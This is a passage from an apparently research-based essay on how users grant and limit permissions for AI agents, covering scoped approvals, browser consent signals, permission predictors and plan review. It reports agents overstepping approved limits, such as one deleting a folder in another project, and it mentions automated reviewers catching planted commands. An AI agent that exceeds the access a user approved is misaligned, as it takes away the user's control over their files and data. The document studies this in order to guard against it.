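Here ≤ means "no broader than", and *e* ⊆ *E* means that the approval includes every effect of the call.

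After a user lets an agent search the sales folder for prices, ConLeash lets it search that folder again without a prompt. ConLeash prompts the user again if the agent tries to search the whole home directory, which exceeds the limit on the source, or to delete a file in the sales folder, which exceeds the limit on effects. When several rules cover a call, the narrowest one applies. If equally narrow rules conflict, ConLeash asks the user.

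ConLeash also tracks sensitive data as it moves between files. If the agent compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive to an outsider, a rule against sending that data still applies, even though the archive has a different name and format.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 recorded work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. By their count, 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of these and Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, while a permanent approval for the whole tool would have stopped none. In one session, an agent that had permission to work on one project deleted a folder in another. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used ConLeash's definition of a call's limits to decide which calls exceeded the user's approval. Auto mode is meant to judge whether an action is dangerous, not whether it resembles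 one the user approved.

### What 16 people can show

Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with the ordinary choice of "Allow", "Deny" or "Always Allow" in a test with 16 people from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. Each participant did three tasks with each design. Participants gave lasting permissions in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary choice, a 3.5-fold difference. With ConLeash, earlier approvals let 41.9% of tool calls run without a new prompt. Thirteen participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

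The difference went the same way for 15 of the 16 participants, which would be very unlikely by chance, so even this small sample can establish its direction. The size of the difference is much less certain, and part of it may come from the layout of the prompt. ConLeash offers several lasting options where the ordinary design offers one, so someone clicking at random would choose a lasting option more often with ConLeash.

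The study also can't show that people chose the right limits. Someone who approves a whole folder to avoid more prompts may again allow more than they have considered. When an agent exceeds a limit, ConLeash prompts the user, which protects them only if they refuse. In Yan's experiment, the people who had asked for such prompts approved most of the overreach they saw.

### Rules for cases nobody foresaw

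A more basic objection is that people can't write good rules for cases they haven't met. Research on file and location sharing from before AI agents supports this. IGERT's *Controlling access to digital content* summarises interviews with 33 people in 15 households about who should have access to their files. The rules they wanted were complex, and setting them in advance was often not enough. Mazurek, Klemperer and colleagues (2011) had people spend a week with a simulated system that let them decide as requests arrived. Their decisions often depended on the situation in ways that traditional fixed rules handle poorly.

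In *PeopleFinder*, a presentation about a location-sharing system, Sadeh (2008) observed that even experts are not very good at defining privacy policies. People's wishes are complicated and change over time, and people often don't understand how others will use their information. According to Virginia Tech's lecture slides *Location Disclosure* (2009), PeopleFinder's rules were accurate 65% to 79% of the time after a short set-up. That may be accurate enough for sharing a location with friends, but not for deciding which files an agent may permanently delete.

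One reply is that a rule doesn't have to fit every case if users keep it for things they would always refuse. Yan's figures allow a rough test of this. The ten "never" rules on private information blocked 20 overreach actions and nothing that the tasks required. The six on spending, sending and deleting blocked 11 overreach actions, but also 11 required ones. For example, a ban on spending stopped the assistant from booking a ride to the airport that the user needed. The prohibitions worked well only where the category contained no actions the user wanted.

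More specific prohibitions can avoid this problem. In three further tasks, Li and colleagues asked each participant to write a prohibition in their own words, such as a ban on sending a particular tax form to anyone else, and then let a live agent work. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions. The three failures came from two people whose wording was too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". Even if the 48 attempts were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 98%.

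Some clear prohibitions also failed in the researchers' automated tests. ConLeash could not enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it had no way to tell external addresses from internal ones. It also cannot handle time limits such as "allow for today".

These results show that people can write enforceable prohibitions when asked, but not that they would think of the right ones on their own. A list of prohibitions also leaves everything else to prompts, approvals or automated review.

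A "never" rule also holds when the user might have given in to a prompt, so it would have prevented the 24 approvals that contradicted an earlier "never". That would have protected anyone who approved because the prompt left out that they hadn't asked for the action, but it would also have blocked the action for anyone who had reconsidered and found it useful.

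## One choice sent to every website or service

A standing rule applies only to the agent it was written for, so someone who uses three assistants has to write it three times. With a preference signal, the user chooses once in a browser or on a device, which then sends the choice with every request in a form the recipient's software can read. noyb points out that browsers already send the user's preferred language this way.

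A browser can send a user's refusal to every website or service, but it cannot enforce that refusal because it cannot see what they do on their own servers. Google stresses this limit in a paper opposing a European version of the idea. The signal works only if recipients obey it, and for about twenty years most of them did not have to.

### Signals that companies could ignore

The first attempt was P3P, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) recommended in 2002. Websites described their data practices to the browser in a fixed code, rather than receiving the user's choice, and the browser compared the code with the user's settings. Internet Explorer blocked certain cookies from sites that sent no acceptable code, but it could not check whether a code was true. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined the codes of 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176.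 Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid code, which people recommended online for getting cookies past Internet Explorer.

Do Not Track, which browsers began to offer around 2011, was simpler. The user ticked a box, and the browser then included a line in each request it sent, asking the recipient not to track the user. Advertisers ignored it, as Dachwitz (2026) recounts in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*.

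In 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default, which gave companies a reason to ignore it. The draft standard required the signal to reflect a user's own choice, and advertising groups argued that a signal from Internet Explorer now reflected Microsoft's choice. Yahoo said it would disregard the browser's signal. Roy Fielding, an editor of the standard, wrote a change to the widely used Apache server software that made it discard the signal when it came from that browser. Microsoft gave up the default in 2015, and the W3C closed its working group in 2019 without having won general compliance.

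The advertisers were right that a box ticked by Microsoft is weak evidence of what the person using the browser wants. But they treated an unticked box as permission to track, even though it is equally weak evidence. The dispute was over which default would apply to the many people who never open the settings.

Germany has since also made compliance voluntary. Its law provides for services that manage a user's consent across websites, but the government let websites ignore the signals these services send. By June 2026, the data protection commissioner had certified one such service, according to Dachwitz.

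### What legal backing changed

Global Privacy Control (GPC), launched in 2020, looks much like Do Not Track to the user, but businesses in several American states must obey it. In California, they must treat the signal as a request not to sell the user's personal information or share it for advertising based on activity on other websites or services. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid the state $1.2 million in 2022 to settle claims that included a failure to honor the signal. Farronato and colleagues count 12 state privacy laws that support GPC. GPC's founder, Zimmeck, reports in *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?* that at least 385,000 websites have implemented it.

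The law still allows a Californian website that receives the GPC signal to collect data for its own purposes, so a user who expects GPC to stop all tracking will be disappointed.

From 1 January 2027, California will also require every browser to include a setting that sends such a signal. The law leaves it to users to turn the setting on. Until now, users of some popular browsers have had to install an extension to send the signal.

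California's privacy statute calls for signals without defaults that presume what the user intends, yet the Brave and DuckDuckGo browsers send GPC by default. Colorado's rules allow this for products marketed as protecting privacy, on the theory that choosing such a browser counts as choosing to send the signal. That is reasonable, but installing a browser is weaker evidence of what a user wants than turning on a setting, since someone may install Brave only because it blocks adverts.

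### The value of choosing once

Farronato and colleagues used the clicks from their banner experiment to estimate what a single choice would be worth. Their model sorts users into "acceptors" (45%), "discerners" (37%) and "rejectors" (18%). Discerners also lean towards accepting, but are more willing to customise. In the model, users pick the option they value most on each website, given how they feel about tracking, the effort of opening the settings, what they think closing the banner does, and a random element specific to that site.

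The researchers converted these values into dollars by valuing the four seconds it takes to open the settings at the participant's hourly wage, over the roughly 53 websites a person visits in a week. For a browser-wide choice, they assigned each user the single option that suits them best across all websites, without letting them vary it by website, and added the value of the 7.3 seconds saved on each banner. Only the differences between rows in this table are meaningful.

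| Policy (dollars per user per week) | All users | Acceptors | Discerners | Rejectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden, closing accepts (common in the US) | 2.03 | 2.69 | 3.43 | −2.63 |
| Neutral banner, closing refuses | 2.58 | 2.66 | 3.28 | 0.91 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | 3.63 | −0.12 |
| The same, and users know that closing accepts | 2.89 | 3.10 | 3.73 | 0.60 |
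| Browser refuses everywhere | 4.98 | 4.76 | 5.24 | 5.03 |
| User chooses once in the browser | 6.63 | 6.94 | 7.01 | 5.03 |

One choice in the browser is worth about $3.70 a week more than the best banner, mainly because it saves time. Refusing has a value of zero in the model, so the $4.98 for a browser that refuses everywhere comes entirely from saved time. Even that policy is worth more than any banner, although it gives four users in five an answer they would not have picked. A neutral banner would match the browser-wide choice only if people dealt with it in 0.64 seconds.

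The ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures. The wages are based on household income, which overstates what one person earns in households where two people work. The model also assumes that users see a banner on every website every week, although websites usually store the answer and some never show a banner. Counting fewer banners would shrink the estimated gain but wouldn't make banners the better option.

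The model also assumes, in the banners' favour, that the random element in people's answers reflects real differences in what they want from one site to the next. If some of it is careless clicking, answering each site separately is worth less than the table implies. Participants' own opinions also suggest this, as 62% said they would prefer one control for all websites and 13% preferred to choose site by site.

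But the model assumes that the browser's own screen is neutral and that everybody answers it. It also assumes that users can send a yes, a no or a customised selection, whereas GPC can only send a refusal. The $3.70 estimate is therefore for a more capable signal than the one Americans have.

### The seven-cent default

The model's most contentious result is that when people close a neutral banner without answering, treating this as acceptance does better than treating it as refusal ($2.65 versus $2.58). Farronato and colleagues therefore call the first arrangement optimal, although European law does not count silence as consent.

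The average doesn't show that users' interests conflict. Compared with a default of refusal, acceptors gain 26 cents a week and discerners 35 cents, while rejectors lose $1.03. Adding these up assumes that a small convenience for many people can outweigh unwanted tracking of a few, and a right to refuse exists to prevent that trade-off. Even someone who accepts the trade-off would want a firmer margin than seven cents.

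The margin may also rest on an error. In the paper's survey results, far more participants thought that closing a banner refused cookies than thought it accepted them, but the description of the model reverses the two figures. This may be a slip in the text, but if the calculations used the reversed figures, they understate how often rejectors close a banner in the false belief that they have refused, and overstate the opposite mistake among people happy to accept. Both errors would make the accept default look better than it is. The paper also doesn't test a default of refusal with users who know what closing does, so it has no equivalent figure to compare with the $2.89.

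Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out effects on other people. When one person accepts tracking, companies can also infer things about others, and counting this would weaken the case for accepting by default. The model also holds the supply of free websites fixed. If users accepted tracking less often and some of these sites began to charge or closed as a result, users would be worse off in a way the table doesn't count. This possibility has dominated the argument in Europe.

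### Article 88b

The European Commission's original draft of the Digital Omnibus would have made preference signals binding. Its Article 88b required websites and apps to accept consent or refusal in machine-readable form, and browser makers to let users send those signals (McDermott, *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*). The draft exempted news media to protect their advertising income.

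The national governments deleted the article in a compromise text of 18 June 2026, after lobbying by the advertising industry and, according to noyb, at the request of Germany, France and Poland. In September, 19 organisations, businesses and academics asked for its return. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) notes that they criticise most of the Omnibus but defend this article as the only simplification in it that would benefit the public.

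The governments left Article 88b out of the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October and kept banners, with two changes (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Websites would not need consent for six listed purposes, such as measuring adverts matched only to the page they appear on. After a refusal, they would have to wait four months before asking again, rather than the six months the Commission had proposed.

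Talks on a final law cannot start until the European Parliament has a position, which KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) expects in February 2027. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and in early October *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Article 88b can therefore still return, but only if Parliament restores it and the governments then accept it.

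### Would people say yes to a browser?

Google's main objection is that far fewer people would consent. It cites modelling by a consultancy in which acceptances fall by 60% to 65% and European businesses lose €40 billion to €50 billion a year in digital advertising revenue. Google argues that people on a website weigh their trust in the publisher and what they get in return, while people choosing in a browser refuse because they are deciding about sites they have never seen.

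The evidence comes from Apple's phones, which since 2021 have made apps ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. About 78% of users refuse, whereas about 70% accept on European websites. But Apple's prompt appears separately in each app, so these figures don't measure what happens when people choose once for everything. The prompt differs from those on European websites in that Apple wrote the question. Google says that a differently worded Apple prompt, about personalised adverts, raised acceptance only from 13% to 25%. That nearly doubles acceptance, which is a large effect for wording, but acceptance is still far below the rate on European websites.

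Farronato and colleagues' model implies nearly the opposite of Google's forecast, because acceptors and discerners, who make up 82% of users, would set their browsers to accept. Neither prediction is based on observing people choose a browser setting. Trust in particular websites matters, but in the American experiment familiarity raised acceptance by only about 10 percentage points, far too little to explain a fall of more than half. If acceptances did fall that much, the more likely reason would be that people's answers depend on who writes the question, and the old 70% would then be as doubtful a measure of what people want as the new figure.

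The financial estimates differ just as widely. Zimmeck estimates that targeted adverts earn publishers about 4% more revenue, and sees no disruption in the states that enforce GPC. The experience of those states is weak evidence for Europe, because American websites are allowed to track everyone who hasn't turned the signal on.

The exemption for news media has drawn criticism from both sides. Publishers' and broadcasters' associations called the Commission's rules "disproportionate and unworkable", Agence Europe reported. noyb replies that exempt media have nothing to lose. Google is more convincing here, because a personalised advert for running shoes on a newspaper's site depends on data from other sites the reader has visited, and those sites would have to obey the signal. Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025) calls the exemption a loophole that would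 distort the advertising market by letting media sites keep collecting data that others could not.

Google also dismissed the signal as "a proven-failed architecture" in a consultation reply quoted in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026). Do Not Track failed because companies could ignore it, but Article 88b would have required them to follow the signal.

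A more serious difficulty is that European law requires consent to be specific and informed. In a position paper published by Lewiatan (2026), Polish business chambers concede that a signal may refuse consent across websites but doubt that it can give valid consent. noyb answers that the Commission's text allows consent for each website and each purpose. Advanced Data Protection Control, a signal developed in Vienna with noyb's help, can express such choices. But each choice for a particular website takes time, and nearly all of the benefit comes from saving time. Users who refuse every website avoid this problem because a refusal does not have to be specific.

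Advertising companies also warn that browser makers would gain power. In an open letter, Alliance Digitale (2026) argues that the change would favour large integrated platforms. Apple's prompt suggests they have a point, since whoever writes the one question everybody answers can influence more choices than any single website can. A rule for browsers would need the same limits on colours, wording and extra clicks that regulators now apply to banners.

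### When an agent answers the banner

Software can also answer consent banners without the website's cooperation. Consent-O-Matic, a browser extension from Aarhus University, asks users once which purposes they allow and then fills in the banners it recognises. Another extension, "I don't care about cookies", hides banners where it can and otherwise chooses the easiest option, which may be to accept everything. An AI agent can answer banners it has never encountered, because it reads the page as a person would.

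An agent clicking "Decline" raises few legal questions, because the website has no consent whether or not the click counts as the user's choice. It is harder to decide whether an agent's "Accept" counts as consent. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines, people can in principle consent through browser settings, provided they can choose separately for each purpose and know which companies will receive the data. An instruction to "allow statistics but never advertising" meets the first condition better than the second. If an agent has no instructions and clicks "Accept" to reach a timetable, the click shows nothing about what its user wants.

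The website receives the same click in both cases, yet the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. An agent's acceptance is therefore a weak basis for tracking. As agents do more browsing, acceptance rates will also become less informative, because they will partly reflect how developers built the agents. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing quickly may teach it to accept wherever refusing takes an extra screen, an obstacle that also deters people from refusing.

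A refusal set in a user's browser also doesn't automatically carry over to an agent's own browser. When ChatGPT's cloud browser visits an airline's website for a traveller, the airline receives the refusal set on the traveller's laptop only if OpenAI copies it to the cloud browser.

### Permissions that travel

A signal about data could replace some of the scattered switches in AI products. "Do not train on my conversations" means much the same whether the user is booking a hotel or correcting an essay, and a person who wants it from one provider probably wants it from the others. Regulators would have to define what it covers, since providers now make different exceptions for rated answers, human review and old chats. In the hotel booking that Kochar and colleagues trace, every company that passes on the traveller's name would also have to pass on the refusal. The traveller could not see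 whether they did, so without inspections and fines companies would probably ignore the signal, as most did with Do Not Track.

A single signal works much less well for actions. Permission to delete files is sensible for an agent tidying a downloads folder but reckless for one working on a company's database. Most of the rules in Yan's experiment were "ask", and a browser that sent "ask" to every service would only bring back the prompts.

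Proposals for portable agent permissions therefore attach limits to a particular agent or task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the system that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. The agent carries a digital token that identifies it, names the user it acts for and lists what it may do, and each service checks the token before it complies. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. The user signs a digital mandate for an exact basket and price or, if they will be away, for limits such as a maximum price. The merchant and the payment company can then verify the mandate.

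Recipients have a better reason to respect these signed permissions than websites had to respect Do Not Track. A merchant who accepts a payment the customer never authorised may have to return the money, while a website profits from tracking people who have refused it until somebody catches it. But a signature proves only that the user signed, so if they signed a mandate as carelessly as people click "Accept", every service that handles it will enforce a limit they never considered.

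## Predicting a user's answers from earlier ones

Standing rules, preference signals and signed mandates all require users to say in advance what they want. Software could instead use a person's earlier answers to permission prompts to predict their answers to new ones, and ask only when the prediction is uncertain. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives two advantages of this over "Always allow": a learned permission extends to similar actions the user hasn't seen yet, and it can fade with time instead of lasting indefinitely.

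### An earlier attempt on phones

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tried this on Android phones in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*. For about a month, 131 people used phones that asked them about once a day whether they would have allowed an app's latest access to something sensitive, such as their location or text messages. The answers had no effect on the app, so participants lost nothing by refusing. They wanted to deny 60% of the 4,224 requests.

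At the time, new versions of Android asked for permission once, when an app first wanted a type of data, and reused that answer. For the median participant, this policy would have matched about 85% of later answers, with 12 prompts. Wijesekera and colleagues built a model that also considered whether the app was visible, what else was on the screen and how other people had answered. It matched 96.8% of answers after 12 prompts, but only 66.6% when it had no answers from the person. Another version used no prompts and instead observed habits such as how people browsed, made calls and locked their screens. It matched 75%, though monitoring these habits could itself intrude on people's privacy.

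Accuracy differed widely between participants. Just over half were "defaulters", who gave the same answer, allow or deny, to at least 90% of requests. The rest, the "contextuals", varied their answers with the situation. Reusing the first answer was correct for 93% of the defaulters' requests but only 64% of the contextuals'. The model cut the contextuals' errors by 43% but was still wrong about a fifth of the time. Prediction therefore worked best for the defaulters, whose wishes a simple rule could already express.

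The model had low confidence in at least one prediction for ten participants, all contextuals, and its median accuracy for these ten was only 60%. More prompts might not have helped, because some of these participants may have been answering at random. For such people, the researchers suggest limiting the prompts and accepting more mistakes. *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* later reported that a similar system cut errors by 75% when tested on 37 people's phones in normal use.

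### Training an assistant to share data

Phone apps request a short list of data types, while an agent may need almost anything a person has ever told it. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant on a website built for the study. Each participant considered 20 tasks, such as retrieving last year's tax filing, from a pool covering eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart home, travel, shopping, work, social life and finance.

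For each piece of data that a tool requested, participants chose "Yes, always share", "Yes, but ask me next time", "No, but ask me next time" or "No, never share". In five of the 20 tasks, the assistant also requested data it didn't need. Every task included a warning that this could happen.

Answers depended heavily on the domain. Participants chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment and 22% of those about finance. They also depended on the person, but many people answered consistently within a domain, and their answers often resembled other people's. The predictor uses both patterns:

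1. A statistical model compares the user's past answers with everyone else's and predicts how the user would answer new requests. It passes on only its most confident predictions, which cover about 35% of requests.
2. A language model reads these predictions along with the user's own past answers, age, education, gender, use of AI and attitudes to privacy.
3. The language model answers "share" or "don't share" and reports how confident it is. If its confidence is below a chosen threshold, the user gets a prompt.

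The predictor was right 85.1% of the time on answers it had not seen. The language model alone scored 84.4% and the comparison with other users alone scored 83.3%, so combining them added little. With a strict confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the predictor then left 74.1% of requests unanswered. With no past answers from the user, it scored 66.9%. Answers from one to four tasks raised this to 77.7%.

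### Errors per 100 requests

The table applies these results to 100 requests with the same mix of answers as the test, where participants shared 69% of the data and withheld 31%. It also includes a crude alternative that shares everything.

| Method | Wrong decisions | Of these, data shared against the user's answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Predictor with no history | 33 | 9 | 0 |
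| Predictor with history, decides every request | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Predictor with history, decides only when confident | 1 or 2 | Not reported | 74 |

Without any history, the predictor makes slightly more mistakes than a policy of sharing everything, but most of its mistakes are withholding data the user would have shared. These are easier to correct than oversharing, because a user can still send a withheld document later but can't take one back from a recipient.

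The strict threshold avoids about 13 mistakes by prompting the user on 74 requests. The predictor would have been right on about 61 of them, so most of the prompts would only confirm its guess. A user who learns that the suggested answer is usually correct may stop reading the prompts and miss the 13 or so where it is wrong.

Using one threshold for all data also works poorly, because accuracy varied by type of data. The predictor was right every time about fitness goals and hobbies but only 59% of the time about payment details. With payment details, it usually erred on the side of caution, withholding 87.5% of those that participants would have shared. Relying on it to book hotels would protect a user's payment details, but few bookings would go through.

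All of these figures exclude people's "ask me next time" answers, because Wu and colleagues trained and scored the predictor only on "always share" and "never share". For data that the tasks needed, about 55% of answers were "ask me next time". The 85.1% therefore measures how well software can reproduce firm answers. It doesn't show whether software can recognise the requests that people want to decide for themselves, which a system would have to do if it promised to ask only when necessary.

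### Predicting clicks and predicting wishes

Accuracy in this study means agreement with what participants clicked, but some of those clicks rested on a misunderstanding of what data the task needed. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, compared with about 38% when they recognised that it wasn't. Many of those who were mistaken would probably have refused if they had understood the task better, so their approvals fail the test of knowing what each option does.

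A predictor that copies such answers will repeat their mistakes. Wu and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they limited most of their later analyses to data that the tasks needed. But among participants who wrongly thought a task needed the data, "always share" was three times as common as "never share", so a predictor trained on these answers would learn to share unnecessary data.

Prediction can also spread a mistake further than a prompt would. In ConLeash, which was tested with 16 users, an approval applies within the limits the user picked. A predictor extends the approval to whatever looks similar, and if it compares users, it can extend one person's mistake to others. Wu and colleagues found that the language model tended to follow the comparison with other users even when it gave a wrong answer.

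Some oversharing matters little. Participants shared the name of their workspace in a messaging app 89% of the time when it wasn't needed, but few people would mind that. They also withheld their Social Security number in 46% of requests for it, and some of these refusals were poorly judged because the task couldn't go ahead without the number. A predictor that had learned from these refusals would hold up the same tasks again.

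### Deciding only what earlier answers imply

*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter method, ARIEL, which decides a request only if an earlier answer implies the new one. For example, someone who gave a bank their full Social Security number to open an account would presumably give it part of the number for the same purpose.

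In ARIEL, a language model ranks types of data by sensitivity and recipients by how much the user trusts them, using the user's past answers where it can. Fixed rules then compare the new request with earlier ones that differ from it in at most one respect. If the user refused to share something with a recipient, ARIEL also refuses to share anything more sensitive with that recipient. If no earlier answer applies, or as many support sharing as refusing, ARIEL asks the user.

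Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on survey answers about smart-home assistants and student records, with 60 past answers per person. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARIEL left 1,203 of 5,000 smart-home requests and 1,339 of 3,020 student-record requests undecided. Gemini alone, though allowed to answer "undetermined", did so only 387 and 695 times, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 79 and 59 times. The models were clearly less accurate on the requests that ARIEL left undecided, so they were deciding many requests that they should have left to the user. This is a reason for caution about the threshold used by Wu and colleagues, which depends on the language model's self-reported confidence, although accuracy did rise as the threshold was tightened.

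ARIEL's reasoning is easy to check because it can show the earlier answer behind each decision. But valid reasoning doesn't help if the user's answers conflict. One person refused to give a finance app their bank details for making transactions, then accepted a request for the same details with no stated purpose. Such contradictions accounted for five of the 20 ARIEL errors that the researchers examined. This person resembles the inconsistent choosers in Goldin and Reck's framework. Even better software may not be able to predict an answer that depends on how or when the question is asked.

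Preferences can also change, and ARIEL doesn't detect this. Once software answers for a user, it collects fewer answers that could reveal a change or a mistake. Flemings and colleagues suggest occasionally asking the user to confirm a decision that ARIEL could have made alone. Designers could get more from these checks by varying the wording or the order of the buttons, and learning only from answers that stay the same.

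A provider that compares users has to collect many people's privacy decisions in one place, which raises a separate question about data use. ARIEL needs only one person's history, and it worked fairly well with a small language model that could run on the user's own device.

### Predicting people from a description

New users have no past answers to learn from. *PRIVACYSIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether language models can predict a person's answers from a description of that person instead. It drew 1,000 people from five published studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. It gave nine models each person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, and for three of the studies their demographics, but none of their decisions about sharing data. The models then predicted each person's answers to seven to ten questions.

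The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of answers with a description of the person and 36.3% without one. These scores look worse than Wu and colleagues' partly because most questions had four or five possible answers instead of two. But on the questions from Wu and colleagues' study, Gemini matched 42.7% of answers, while predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone matched 54.0%. That comparison favours the simpler method, because Flemings and Annavaram worked out the common answers from data that included the people they were predicting. Even so, the result is consistent with the table above, where a predictor given only a person's background did no better than sharing everything.

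Users' stated attitudes to privacy were often less useful for predicting their answers than their experience with AI, which is consistent with the weak correlation between attitudes and clicks in the American banner experiment. Frequent AI users' answers were the hardest to predict. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treated familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share. Larger models and longer reasoning barely improved the predictions.

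Past decisions are much more informative. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) describes software that writes a short profile of each person from their earlier decisions and revises the profile until it reproduces those decisions. With some refinements, the profiles predicted up to 87% of decisions in the smart-home data. Users could also read and correct such a profile, which they can't easily do with a statistical model.

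### Learning when a developer wants to be asked

Programmers may care more about whether an agent consults them at the right moments than about any single action it takes. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced programmers for *Hedwig*, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. Hedwig is a programming agent that learns when to check in by adjusting a formula after each approval or refusal. The formula has 13 inputs, including the size of the proposed change, the developer's past answers and whether the file affects security.

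The formula gives each action a score between 0 and 1. In the researchers' demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 runs silently, one between 0.20 and 0.90 runs but appears in a list for later review, and one below 0.20 needs the developer's approval. Firm prohibitions apply regardless of the score. Hedwig therefore lets many uncertain actions run, which is reasonable for edits the developer can undo, but it doesn't yet account for whether an action is reversible.

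Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with invented developers and 11 changes to a small program. For a cautious developer, another AI model judged that four of the changes needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about those four and two others. For a permissive developer, it asked four times when no check-in was needed. Claude Code, given written instructions describing the same preferences, asked the cautious developer about two of the four changes that needed a check-in and never interrupted the permissive developer. The researchers ran each test once and describe the tests as illustrative.

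Hedwig also assumes that a developer who approves at least 90% of requests wants fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of prompts overall, so by this standard the typical user would get fewer check-ins, whether they were happy with the agent's requests or had stopped reading them. Salerno and colleagues' warning about fatigue applies here, because each careless approval makes the next check-in less likely.

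### How automated review differs

Automated review also replaces prompts with a model's decision, but the model decides by the provider's standard of what is too dangerous or too far from the task, not by predicting what the user would say. That standard is much the same for everyone, so two people who give an agent the same task may get the same decision even if one of them has always refused that kind of request.

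Prediction is more useful where reasonable people disagree. Wu and colleagues' participants were almost evenly split on sharing their employment details, so a single rule for everyone would be wrong for about half of them. A reviewer that classifies such a request as harmless would not block it, so a user who objects would need a standing rule or a predictor that had learned from their earlier refusals.

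Automated review is better suited than prediction to actions that hardly anyone wants, such as deleting a company's live database. Few users have ever refused such a request, so a predictor would have little to learn from, while a reviewer can detect the danger without any earlier answers. Automated review also doesn't repeat the user's careless approvals. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the planted commands, whereas a predictor trained on the testers' answers would have learned to approve most of them.

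Attackers are another reason not to rely on prediction alone. Wijesekera et al. and Flemings et al. both assume that nobody is trying to fool their systems. An attacker could disguise a theft as something the user always approves. An agent could use both methods, with the reviewer blocking dangerous actions and the predictor choosing among the rest. But the provider would still set the reviewer's standard, and it may tolerate more risk than the user would because it gains from finished tasks.

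None of these studies asked people whether they would rather trust a predictor or an automated reviewer, so the evidence on trust is indirect. Most of Wu and colleagues' participants were willing to delegate some decisions, and 83% chose "always share" at least once when the assistant requested only necessary data. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.0% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted, and 55.1% when safeguards limited risky actions. Automated review is one such safeguard, so this finding gives it some support. However, 22.4% refused blanket permissions and wanted to be asked each time, and 62.6% of the wider sample sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

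Trust may also fall when people see mistakes. The share of Wu and colleagues' participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17% to 26% in tasks where the assistant requested unneeded data, though having fewer such tasks may explain part of the rise. Those participants saw every request, whereas a predictor that wrongly decides to share data does so without a prompt. Users could keep trusting it because they never see these mistakes.

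## Asking about plans and consequential steps

Prediction and automated review reduce prompts by making decisions for the user. An agent can instead ask the user about larger decisions, such as the plan for a whole task or a step that spends money. People may well read a handful of these questions more carefully than dozens about clicks and searches, but that helps only if they can judge the plans and steps they are asked about.

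### How plan approval works

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research agent from Microsoft that browses websites, runs code and handles files. It agrees a plan with the user before it starts:

1. If the request is unclear, the agent asks the user about it.
2. It writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language.
3. The user edits the steps, asks for a different plan or accepts. The agent carries out no step until the user accepts.
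4. The agent works through the steps. The user can pause it, change later steps or take over its browser.
5. If the plan stops working, the agent proposes a new one and waits for approval again.

Disagreements are easy to settle at this stage because no work is lost. For example, a user who wants a laptop charger may know that only Microsoft's website sells the official one, and can correct a plan that starts on Amazon.

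An accepted plan can leave many of the agent's actions unspecified. In three of the four task sets that Mozannar and colleagues used for testing, the median plan had only two steps, so a single step could cover many clicks. Magentic-UI therefore also checks individual actions. Its developers labelled each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a model determines each time whether the click needs approval.

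### Why people send plans back

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but the rates would differ even if users read both equally well. Most commands are harmless, whereas plans involve choices that sensible people disagree about, so even a perfect reviewer might reject many of them. Users also often reject a plan because they want to change part of it, not because they want the agent to stop. Anthropic doesn't separate rejections that caught a mistake from those that added a new request.

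When Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, most edits to plans added personal preferences. Several participants wanted the agent to ask more questions, such as what their budget was or whether they were vegan before it recommended a restaurant, and two wanted it to ask all its questions at once. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* were similarly frustrated when the agent they supervised chose among several valid options without consulting them, although it did ask before placing an order.

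An edited plan is better evidence of what someone wants than a click on "Allow", because the person has to put the preference into words. People may still miss faults in a plan, and researchers need plans with known flaws to test how well people find them.

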